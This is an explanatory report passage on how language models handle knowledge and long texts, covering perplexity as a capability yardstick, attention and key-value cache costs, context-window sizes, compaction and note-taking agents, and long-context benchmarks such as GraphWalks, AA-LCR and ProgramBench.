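The testing company Artificial Analysis already deducts points for wrong answers on its 6,000-question AA-Omniscience test. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct answers, about 53 percent. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88 percent of the time and otherwise declined to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, gave a wrong answer in about 50 percent of such cases, with almost no change in its share of correct answers. Google has since released stronger models, but these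 two show how a model can become more reliable without knowing much more.

People also misjudge their own memory, sometimes by trusting it too little. In tests of former psychology students many years after the course, those with the longest gaps were unaware that they were remembering the material accurately. Undue doubt leads someone relying on the answer to make an unnecessary check, but they may not notice undue confidence. For example, a researcher who asks a model to recall the settings used in an obscure training experiment may get numbers that look right but are wrong, and then spend a week on a failed replication.

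### Perplexity as a yardstick

Question sets go out of date as models improve, so some researchers prefer to measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The standard measure is perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, computes it from the same error that training reduces, the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token. The average over all *n* tokens of a text is the log-perplexity, also called the loss:

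log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

perplexity = *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the log-perplexity is about 0.92 and the perplexity about 2.5. This means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction. A good predictor is also a good compressor, as in the experiment by Morris and colleagues.

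In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that progress in AI comes mainly from training better compressors. Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and to agree on limits not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

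Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same despite being nearly three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from post-training. The post also notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison, and that the set of held-out code is small.

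Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but a poor basis for a limit on its own. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good results. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

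| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text equally well, but their scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored below o1 and o3. A limit based on loss, which measures prediction error, could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet differ less, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

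Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pre-training and is hard to compare between companies, so the two scientists disagree more about how far to rely on it than about what it measures. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the metric. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable. They still support a perplexity limit as one measure among several.

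The scores of GPT-4o and o3 matter more to the argument about wide reading than the dispute over limits does. Raschka describes pre-training as giving a model its knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it. By this account, o3 gained 22 points mostly by making better use of what pre-training had already stored. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further post-training of existing models could produce an AI researcher better than any human, even if the models got no better at predicting text.

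## How much text can be kept in view, and how notes extend it

A model needs a paper in its context window to work from the exact wording, because its weights store little of its training text word for word. The size of that window depends largely on the computation and memory required by attention, the part of the model that relates each word to the words before it.

### Attention and its costs

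A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises these vectors in a stack of layers. The last token's final vector determines what the model predicts next. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. Without attention, "bank" would mean the same thing in "river bank" and "bank account", according to three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026).

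The layer computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. For "bank" in "the river bank", attention then works like this:

1. The layer multiplies the query of "bank" by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products. The total is a score for how relevant that token is to "bank".
2. It scales the scores and converts them into shares that add up to 1. If "river" has a scaled score of 2 and "the" has 0, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12.
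3. It multiplies each token's value by its share and adds the results, so "bank" takes in mostly the value of "river".

The example leaves out "bank" itself, which also gets a share. *KVSeal* (2026) gives the whole calculation as one formula:

output = softmax(*qK*ᵀ ÷ √*d*) *V*

Here *q* is the query, *K* and *V* are the keys and values of all the tokens so far, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax converts scores into shares. Each layer runs this calculation many times in parallel, in units called heads, which can learn to pick up different relations between words.

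Reading 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 of these comparisons in each head, and reading a million takes about 500 billion. Text a thousand times as long takes a million times as many comparisons. When the model writes its answer, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a token takes more computation to produce after a long text than after a short one.

Memory is the other cost. A token's key and value stay the same once the model has computed them, and every later token needs them, so the software stores them in what engineers call the key-value cache. three.dev works out its size for Llama 1, Meta's model from early 2023. The largest version had 80 layers of 64 heads, and each key or value consisted of 128 numbers of two bytes:

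2 × 128 numbers × 64 heads × 80 layers × 2 bytes = 2,621,440 bytes per token

Each token, roughly four characters of text, takes about 2.5 megabytes of memory. A single conversation of a million tokens would therefore take 2.5 terabytes, the memory of 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In practice, Llama 1 accepted only 2,048 tokens. Until 2022, standard software also kept the scores for every pair of tokens in memory, which would have raised the total to 130.5 terabytes. A method called FlashAttention removed the extra 128 terabytes by computing the scores in small blocks and discarding them.

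Developers have since made the cache almost 3,000 times smaller. These are three.dev's figures for a million tokens, although some of the older models could not accept that many:

| Model | Year | Main saving | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | 2023 | None | 2.5 terabytes |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | Groups of heads share keys and values | 320 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | Stores keys and values in compressed form | 68.6 gigabytes |
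| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | Uses one byte per number | 46.9 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | Stores fewer entries than there are tokens | 3.4 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | Layers share caches, with half a byte per number | 0.89 gigabytes |

Some designs also reduce computation by applying attention to only part of the text. In DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, according to *XM-Sparse* (2026), a small component scores all earlier tokens at each step and picks the highest-scoring ones for full attention. The software still has to store the whole cache, because a token that is irrelevant now may matter later. According to *DisSparse* (2026), some heads draw on much of the text and others on very little, so picking any fixed number of tokens wastes computation on some heads and drops important text from others.

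*DeepSeek-V4* describes merging the cache entries of neighbouring tokens while keeping the most recent tokens separate. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27 percent of V3.2's computation per token and 10 percent of its cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that lengthening the context from 4,000 to a million tokens increases the computation per new token by only a quarter. Another method moves most of the cache to the computer's ordinary memory and keeps a small set of summaries on the chip. With this method, *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) reports 8.4 milliseconds per new token at a million tokens of context and 10.7 at two million.

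In the merged designs, the model keeps a detailed record of the latest passage and a coarser one of everything before it, so text can be more or less in view. This is a little closer to how a person remembers a book while reading it.

Long contexts remain expensive on many models. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, measured the cost of producing a token on rented chips at different window sizes. Increasing the window from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens multiplied the cost by 3.6 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 for Kimi K2.6 and 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

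### Current windows

Several leading models accept about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a million, as does LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic* for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon accepts 1,048,576, according to AI Toolbox.

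Belcak and colleagues compared the context windows of slightly older models with the lengths of well-known books. The last column below adds the time a person would need to read that much text at 238 words a minute, though people read novels slightly faster.

| Book or window | Words | Tokens | Hours to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 48,000 | 64,000 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 window | 150,000 | 200,000 | 11 |
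| *Great Expectations* | 184,000 | 245,000 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 window | 192,000 | 256,000 | 13 |
| *The Lord of the Rings* | 481,000 | 640,000 | 34 |
| *War and Peace* | 566,000 | 753,000 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash window | 750,000 | 1,000,000 | 53 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol window | 790,000 | 1,050,000 | 55 |

The 53 hours come from dividing 750,000 words by 238 and then by 60.

Some smaller companies advertise larger windows. On December 2, 2026, the start-up Subquadratic announced Savant, a model with a 4-million-token window, according to Dotson's *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* (2026). In May the company had offered a model with a 12-million-token window. Both figures come from the company and measure how much text the models accept, which may be more than they can use well.

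Subquadratic's chief executive, Alex Whedon, told Dotson that its business customers typically use only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. Whedon sells long windows and so has a reason to say people underuse them, but prices also give customers a reason to use fewer tokens. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for the whole request if the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. Filling the input once costs about $18. When an agent resends the same text at each step, the stored input costs a tenth as much, or about $1.80 a step.

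### Human working memory

In a 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan concluded that adults can hold about four chunks in mind at once when they can't rehearse or group them. A chunk is anything a person already knows as a unit. Most people can remember the letters F, B, I, C, I and A as two chunks, FBI and CIA.

The 250,000-to-1 ratio between a model's million tokens and a person's four chunks means very little, because a chunk has no fixed size. In a 1980 study by Anders Ericsson and colleagues, a student practised recalling strings of digits for about 230 hours and went from 7 digits to 79. The student, a keen runner, remembered many groups of digits as running times, but could still recall only about six letters.

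Ericsson and Walter Kintsch later argued that skilled people store material in long-term memory as they work and keep cues in mind for retrieving it quickly. They called this long-term working memory, and ordinary reading is an example. If an experimenter interrupts people halfway through a story with an unrelated task, they read the next sentence slightly more slowly but understand the rest about as well. The interruption would harm comprehension much more if readers held the story so far only in a four-chunk store.

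Reading times also suggest that people use more than the last few words. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues, 2026) predicted how long people would spend on each word from how unexpected the word was to GPT-2, a small early model. The researchers varied how many preceding tokens GPT-2 could use. In most of their data, 2 to 4 tokens gave fairly good predictions, somewhat longer contexts gave worse ones, and 500 to 1,000 tokens gave the best. Part of the benefit of long contexts came from tracking people and things across sentences. When the researchers replaced repeated mentions with pronouns, the benefit fell by 20 to 40 percent. GPT-2 can process only about 1,000 tokens, so the experiment could not test for effects across a whole chapter.

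People can also reread. Between 10 and 15 percent of eye movements in reading go backwards, and a reader who has lost track of a character can turn back fifty pages. Notes let people return to what they read years earlier. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann recorded decades of reading on about 90,000 index cards, cross-referenced by number, which helped him write dozens of books.

### Working with a short history

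An agent can also reopen documents and keep notes in files. But on a long job, every command, search result and document it opens usually joins its history, which the model has to process at each step. To test whether the model needs all of this in view, Belcak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol with the full history and with compaction, which replaces the history with a short summary.

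With a limit of 24,000 tokens, for example, the software prompted the model at 18,000 to stop work and write a handover note. The model then continued in a fresh context containing only the original task and the note. The researchers tried limits from 48,000 tokens down to 8,000 on six benchmarks of long tasks. Three of these were SWE-bench Verified (fixing 500 faults in real software projects), Terminal-Bench (89 command-line jobs) and FRAMES (824 questions that each draw on 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles). The table gives the percentage of tasks each model got right.

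| Benchmark and model | Full history | Best result with compaction | 16,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 | 70.0 | 74.8 | 68.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT 5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.5 | 47.2 | 52.8 | 48.3 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 88.8 | 85.4 |
| FRAMES, Opus 4.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 79.6 |
| FRAMES, GPT 5.6 Sol | 90.2 | 88.7 | 87.1 |

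Across all six benchmarks and every limit, compaction changed Opus 4.5's accuracy by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points and GPT 5.6 Sol's by −3.3 to +4.4. Many of these differences could be due to chance. For example, Opus 4.5's 5.6-point gain on Terminal-Bench is five extra tasks out of 89.

Many of the tasks were also not very long. With the full history, the median software repair took 32,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT 5.6 Sol, so most runs finished without any compaction at the loosest limit of 48,000 tokens. FRAMES is the closest of the six to combining research papers, and both models lost a little accuracy on it at every limit.

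Belcak and colleagues found that ordinary summaries made worse handover notes, because they gave every fact similar weight and overemphasised whatever the history repeated. The best notes contained a nearly word-for-word copy of the task, the current plan, and the facts and file locations needed for the remaining work. They also listed failed approaches so that the model wouldn't try them again.

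The researchers then made the models write a new note after every action. Opus 4.5 scored 70.2 percent on the software repairs, almost the same as with its full history, and GPT 5.6 Sol lost 2.0 points. The median task never needed more than 9,000 tokens in view. Smaller open models were less robust. The 16,000-token limit lowered the software repair scores of all five that the researchers tried. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0 to 3.6 percent, mostly because its long-winded working left little room for progress between notes.

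### Reading selectively

For tasks with long inputs, the researchers stored the documents as files instead of pasting the whole text into the window, and gave the agent commands to search for words and open short passages. One task was to work out which of three research papers cited which. The agent searched two of them for the name of the third, found it in a list of references, and read the first 1,000 characters of that paper to check its title. Another was to translate a sentence from Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea, using a grammar of 19,000 lines. The agent searched for a word from the sentence and opened 36 lines around a match.

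Across seven benchmarks, selective reading changed Opus 4.5's accuracy by −0.4 to +40 percentage points, and GPT 5.6 Sol's by +1.0 to +30.9. The largest gain was Opus 4.5's rise from 60 to 100 percent on a test that hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text. Some of those texts were about 500,000 tokens long, more than twice Opus 4.5's context window, so the version meant to read everything could not have held them.

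A set of 100 questions on real reports and legal documents gives a fairer comparison, because the documents average about 100,000 tokens and fit in both models' context windows. On these questions, Opus 4.5 improved from 65 to 84 percent and GPT 5.6 Sol from 82 to 83 percent.

Extra reasoning and searching may also explain some of the improvement. On LOONG, a test with 1,600 questions about sets of financial reports, legal cases or papers, Opus 4.5 scored about ten points higher when it read selectively than when it had the full text. But it also wrote more than 3,000 tokens per question when it read selectively, compared with about 200 when it had the full text.

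The savings depend on the prices assumed. Belcak and colleagues estimated that the long tasks would cost 2.2 to 8.8 times less with compaction, and the long inputs 4.4 to 233 times less with selective reading. These estimates assume that providers would charge less for requests with small windows, which they mostly don't. At list prices, compaction usually made the long tasks more expensive for GPT 5.6 Sol, because it wrote more and reused less stored text. On LOONG, the bill fell even at list prices, from $1,368 to about $500 for Opus 4.5, and from $1,090 to about $250 for GPT 5.6 Sol at the two looser limits.

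Belcak and colleagues also describe a task on which compaction must eventually fail. An agent tosses a coin repeatedly and is later asked for the result of one particular toss. A note of fixed length can't record an unlimited series of tosses, so the agent will eventually lose results it could be asked for. They point out that the software could save every message to a file and let the agent search it. The agent would then read its old history selectively, as it would any other long document.

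This works when the agent knows what to look for. It can tell where to search from a request for the 400th toss, or from a question that contains a rare word or the name of a paper. But if a researcher asks for a better training method, nothing in the request indicates that the useful sentence is in a statistics paper on the shelf. Despite their bolder title, Belcak and colleagues accept that some tasks may benefit from long contexts and that they have not proved that short ones are always enough.

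The full text did help in *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which asked questions about whole books of up to 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.3 answered 74.3 percent correctly with the whole book in its window and 69.3 percent when it searched the book as an agent. Almost all of the difference came from two of the four sets of questions. On NovelHopQA, whose questions link several passages, it got 75.8 percent right with the full text and 43.4 percent by searching. On NovelQA, both methods scored about 72 percent. Searching cost roughly a third as much.

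### Notes, recursion and teams

Agents don't necessarily take useful notes without training or instructions. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a tool for recording findings, mistakes and next steps, and let them decide when to use it. GPT-5.5 never wrote a note in 337 attempts and answered only 13.1 percent of the questions, against 56.7 percent when the book was in its context window. In the experiments by Belcak and colleagues, the software instructed the model to write a note whenever its context filled up, which may be one reason those agents did so much better.

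Models can be trained to take notes. Zhang and colleagues had GLM-5.3 insert notes into records of earlier searches, most of which had succeeded. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 6,000 of these records and then rewarded it for correct answers and well-placed notes. Its accuracy rose from 36.9 to 67.8 percent, though it never had more than 20,000 tokens in view. This was close to the score of the GLM-5.3 agent, which is about 100 times as large.

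Commercial models now come with similar aids. claudekit, a third-party changelog, lists a memory tool, compaction and the clearing of old tool results among the features that Claude Fable 5 supported at its launch in June 2026. The memory tool lets an agent save files outside its window and read them in a later session. A model with fixed weights can therefore use a lesson from an earlier session if it saved the lesson and opens the right file.

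*Realize What Matters* (2026) describes ReadAgent, a system that divides a document into pages and writes a short gist of each. To answer a question, the model reads all the gists and reopens a few pages in full. Because it writes the gists before it receives the question, a gist may omit the detail that matters, and the model may then never reopen the right page.

Recursive Language Models, introduced in 2025, keep a long text outside the context window as data in a programming environment. The model writes code to pick out small pieces, calls itself on them and combines the results. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), this method beat the underlying models at finding and combining information, even on texts short enough to fit in the window.

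Several agents can also share the reading. A leading agent gives each worker part of the text, and the workers' searches and reasoning take up no space in the leader's window. *PARSER* (2026) explains why many earlier systems of this kind struggled with questions that need several steps. Those systems sent every worker the same fixed question before any of them had read anything. If the question is where the inventor of a device went to school, the worker with the school records can't recognise the answer until the inventor's name has been found. PARSER trains the leader to send out new questions as answers come back.

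A year's scientific articles, at about 30 billion tokens, would fill 30,000 windows of a million tokens each. If 30,000 agents each read one window and sent a 500-token report to a lead agent, the lead agent would receive 15 million tokens, far more than its own window holds. It would need another layer of agents to summarise the reports, each of which would already be 2,000 times shorter than the text it covered.

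People have organised reading this way for a long time. Volunteers for the *Oxford English Dictionary* read thousands of books in the 19th century and copied quotations onto slips of paper, so the editors could describe how writers used a word without reading all the books themselves. The results depended on what the volunteers thought worth copying, and they favoured unusual words over ordinary ones. James Murray, the editor, complained of finding about fifty slips for the rare word "abusion" and fewer than five for "abuse".

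A person with an index and an agent with a search tool can both answer questions from a library too large to hold in view, so neither four chunks nor a million tokens limits how much text they can use. The limit is tighter for material that a reader has to consider together. A reader can look up figures one page at a time, but to notice that a side result in one paper explains a failure in another, they need both facts in view at once. If the facts are in view only as notes, whoever took the notes had to think each one worth recording before anyone knew they were connected.

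## Whether models understand long texts as well as people

A model can consult any text in its context window, but it may not be able to use all of it. Researchers test this with questions that depend on different amounts of the text, from a single hidden sentence to the plot of a whole novel. A model can do very well on questions that depend on little of the text and badly on those that depend on much of it, even when the texts are equally long.

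### Finding facts and following links

The simplest test is to hide one fact in a long text and ask a model to find it. In 2023 the engineer Greg Kamradt inserted a sentence recommending a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park into a collection of essays on other subjects, then asked models for the best thing to do in the city. Nothing else in the essays resembled the answer, so a model could pass by matching a few words.

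Whether earlier models found a fact depended on where it was in the text. Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 20 short documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. The model got about 76 percent of questions right when that document came first, 63 percent when it came last and 54 percent when it came in the middle, compared with 56 percent when it had no documents. The whole input was only about 4,000 tokens long, but people still cite this result, known as "lost in the middle", as if it described models in general. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) describe current leading models as remarkably good at finding a planted item in long texts. They add that such tests show only that a model can access the text, not that it understands it.

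In MRCR, a test OpenAI released in 2025, the planted items resemble each other. A long conversation might contain eight requests for a poem about tapirs, each followed by a different poem, and the model has to reproduce the third poem. Searching for the word "tapir" doesn't help, because it appears in all eight requests. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent on the version with eight similar items and a million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the previous September, scored 18.5 percent.

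GraphWalks requires a model to trace links. It fills the context window with a list of one-way connections between points that have random names. A tiny version would look like this:

a1 → b2, a1 → c3, b2 → d4, c3 → d4, c3 → e5, d4 → a1

In a "parents" question, the model must find the points that lead directly to d4, which are b2 and c3. In a "breadth-first search" question, it might have to find the points exactly two steps from a1, which are d4 and e5. In the real test, the connections needed for one answer may be hundreds of thousands of tokens apart.

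The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's answer that is right) with recall (the share of the right answer that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that answered only "d4" to the second question would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives these results, multiplied by 100:

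| Model | Search, 256,000 tokens | Search, 1 million | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

Anthropic took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI's announcement. For the Claude models, it reworded the search question and corrected the scoring rule, which may account for part of the gap between the two companies' scores.

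A model's effective context is the longest input on which it still performs a given task well. With a pass mark of 85, Mythos 5 has an effective context of at least a million tokens on the parents questions, but somewhere between 256,000 and a million on the search questions. A figure for effective context is therefore misleading without a task and a pass mark.

GraphWalks measures how well a model keeps track of scattered details, but an agent could write a short program that answers every question correctly at any length. The names in the test are also random, so answering doesn't require understanding what they mean.

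Harder questions can lower models' scores even when the text stays the same length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and several open models on artificial tasks of 128,000 tokens. The leading models did quite well on several of the basic versions, but every model's scores fell sharply as the tasks became harder.

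### Reasoning across documents

In August 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-LCR, a set of 100 questions about material such as company reports, legal documents and government consultations. Each question comes with several documents that total about 100,000 tokens on average. A question might identify a company only by a fall in its quarterly profit, then ask for another figure from the same quarter. The model has to identify the company before it can look up the answer.

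When the test launched, OpenAI's o3 led with 69 percent. By mid-November 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 led Artificial Analysis' revised version, *AA-LCR v1.1*, with 88.7 percent, just ahead of Step 5 Preview with 88.3. The revision may account for some of the rise, but models have clearly improved at this task.

LongBench v2, which Yushi Bai and colleagues introduced in late 2024, has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. For some questions, the model has to identify the culprit in a detective story. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 57.7 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Later scores aren't always comparable, because some developers leave questions out. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives results for all 503 questions and for a set of 416, which leaves out 40 percent of the questions about code repositories. Those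 questions have by far the longest texts.

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 tasks in English and Chinese, with texts of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. In one type of task, the model must find every passage that contradicts another in the same document, which a keyword search can't do. Most models could use less text effectively than their developers claimed, and extending this effective context raised scores more than adding weights did.

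Chen and Wu's team had five leading models draft the questions and answers, which people then checked. The team found that models were better at suggesting what an answer might include, while people were more reliable at judging whether each part was correct. Splitting the work this way made a large test practical, but it probably left out kinds of question that none of the five models would produce.

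The newest models still have trouble with long medical records. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* scores summaries of a patient's scattered files, of the sort an insurance assessor might need. A summary passes only if it is complete and does not contradict the record. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, 43.9 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 41.7 percent each.

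Most of the failures were omissions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 96.7 percent for accuracy and GPT-6.2 Sol 98.9 percent, but no model scored above 64.8 percent for completeness. An assessor can check each statement in a summary against the file, but they would have to read the whole file to find out that the model had left out an old back injury.

Strict marking makes some tests look harder than others. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests whether agents follow instructions over a long context, and an attempt counts only if it meets every criterion. Claude Fable 5 scored 36.2 percent in July 2026, when no model from another company had reached 25 percent. If a task had 20 independent criteria and an agent met each one 95 percent of the time, it would pass only about 36 percent of its attempts. An agent can therefore score low on such a test while understanding most of the instructions, though missing even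 one can matter a great deal at work.

### Following a whole novel

Novels are difficult because later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, and the answer to a question may not appear in any single sentence. In 2024 Marzena Karpinska and colleagues built a test called NoCha from 67 novels, most of them too recent for models to know from training. Readers of each book wrote pairs of claims about it, one true and one false. One claim might be that Clara hides a letter because she fears her brother, and the other that she hides it to protect him. A model had to judge both claims correctly to score a point, so random guessing would score 25 percent. GPT-4o did best, with 55.8 percent.

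Having people read novels and write questions about them is expensive, so Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model write the questions for *SagaScale* from Wikipedia plot summaries and excerpts from the books. They removed every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book, which eliminated most of the original 11,584. The final set has 1,124 questions about 103 English and Chinese novels of up to a million tokens.

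Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6 percent of the questions correctly with the whole book in its context window, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 72.1 percent. The researchers checked 100 of the questions by hand and found faults in five, so even a perfect reader might score only about 95 percent. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was about equally accurate on books of every length. This seems to conflict with *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2026), which found that none of seven leading models kept a stable understanding of novels beyond 64,000 tokens. Those models were also from 2025 or earlier, so age doesn't explain the difference.

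The tasks may explain it. Hamilton and Hicke's team asked models to summarise the plot, describe the state of the story's world and say how much time had passed. A model can often answer a question about one event from a few passages, but to work out how much time has passed, it must add up every "next morning" and "two years later" in the book.

In *Attention Flows*, Hicke and colleagues compared Wikipedia's summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They matched each sentence of a summary to the chapters it described to measure how much weight the summary gave to different parts of the book. The models emphasised the endings more than the Wikipedia editors did.

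The matching was imperfect, since the model that did it had an F1 score of 80 against two expert annotators. A different emphasis also isn't necessarily a misunderstanding, because a reader could reasonably think the ending matters most. But the result shows a difference that questions about individual events wouldn't reveal.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

ProgramBench tests whether an agent can build up an understanding over a long task. The agent receives a finished program and its user documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It has no internet access and can't use tools that turn the program back into code.

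One task is to rebuild jq, a small tool that extracts data from structured files. The agent can give jq an input, look at the output, work out the rule and write code that follows it. Hidden tests then compare the new program with the original. Other tasks include rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database, and FFmpeg, which converts video.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that the model passed 87.6 percent of the hidden tests. Fable 5 passed 86.3 percent and Claude Opus 5 passed 85.4 percent. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 programs because the originals performed unreliably on the tests, and it removed the usual six-hour time limit.

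The 87.6 percent score is an average over tests, not the share of rebuilt programs that worked fully. A copy of SQLite that passed nine tests in ten could still corrupt data. Anthropic calls ProgramBench a strong measure of long-context coding, and some attempts used the full million-token window. But the source code of these programs is public and models have probably seen much of it in training, so the score may partly reflect what they learned then.

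### Why accuracy falls with length

A longer text usually contains more passages that resemble the answer, puts the evidence further from the question and gives the model more to process. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by varying one at a time.

The effect of position is the easiest to isolate, because an experimenter can move the same fact around in a text of fixed length, as Liu and colleagues did. Leading models can now largely find a single fact wherever it appears. However, their summaries emphasise the endings of texts, which suggests that position may still have a milder effect when a task requires the whole text.

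Distractors are passages that look relevant but are wrong, such as last year's sales figure in a search for this year's. In 2025 Kelly Hong and colleagues at Chroma, a database company, tested 18 models and found that even one distractor could lower accuracy, and that the drop tended to be larger in longer texts. They called the general decline in performance as texts get longer "context rot".

Length could also do harm on its own through the way attention works. Suppose one relevant token has a scaled score of *s* and *n* other tokens each have a score of 0. The relevant token's share of attention is then:

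share = *e*ˢ ÷ (*e*ˢ + *n*)

A relevant token with a score of 10 gets 96 percent of the attention among 1,000 other tokens but only 2 percent among a million. Its score would have to rise by about 6.9 to get 96 percent again. Real models have many attention heads and can learn to give relevant tokens much higher scores, so this dilution makes long texts harder, but not impossible, to process.

In another 2025 experiment, Yufeng Du and colleagues found that models became less accurate as the input grew longer, even when they could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. Accuracy still fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, which contains no distractors, and when they put the evidence immediately before the question, where position should do little harm. It also fell when they blocked the models from attending to the irrelevant tokens, so diluted attention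 can't be the whole explanation.

The remaining gap may come from a shortage of long training examples. Most documents on the web are short, and developers usually do most of pre-training on fairly short stretches of text because long ones take more computation to process. A model therefore gets little practice in connecting facts half a million tokens apart. *LongBench Pro* found that extending effective context helps more than adding weights, which fits this explanation. The rise from 68.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79.4 for Claude Mythos 5 on the million-token search questions also fits, although Anthropic hasn't said what caused it.

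Some of the apparent decline comes from the tests. In *SagaScale*, average accuracy with the full text was 6.3 points lower across all books than across those under 128,000 tokens. The gap was 6.8 points when software gave the models only three short excerpts from each book, so they never had to read a long text. Longer novels may have harder plots, and the right excerpt is also harder to find in them.

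Tests also differ in how they handle texts that don't fit in a model's window. Du and colleagues counted such cases as failures, so DeepSeek-V3 scored 9.3 percent with the full text. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which gives agents the same tasks with 8,000 to 256,000 tokens of material, keeps only the most recent part that fits. A model with a small window may then fail because it never received the evidence.

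### What the human scores measure

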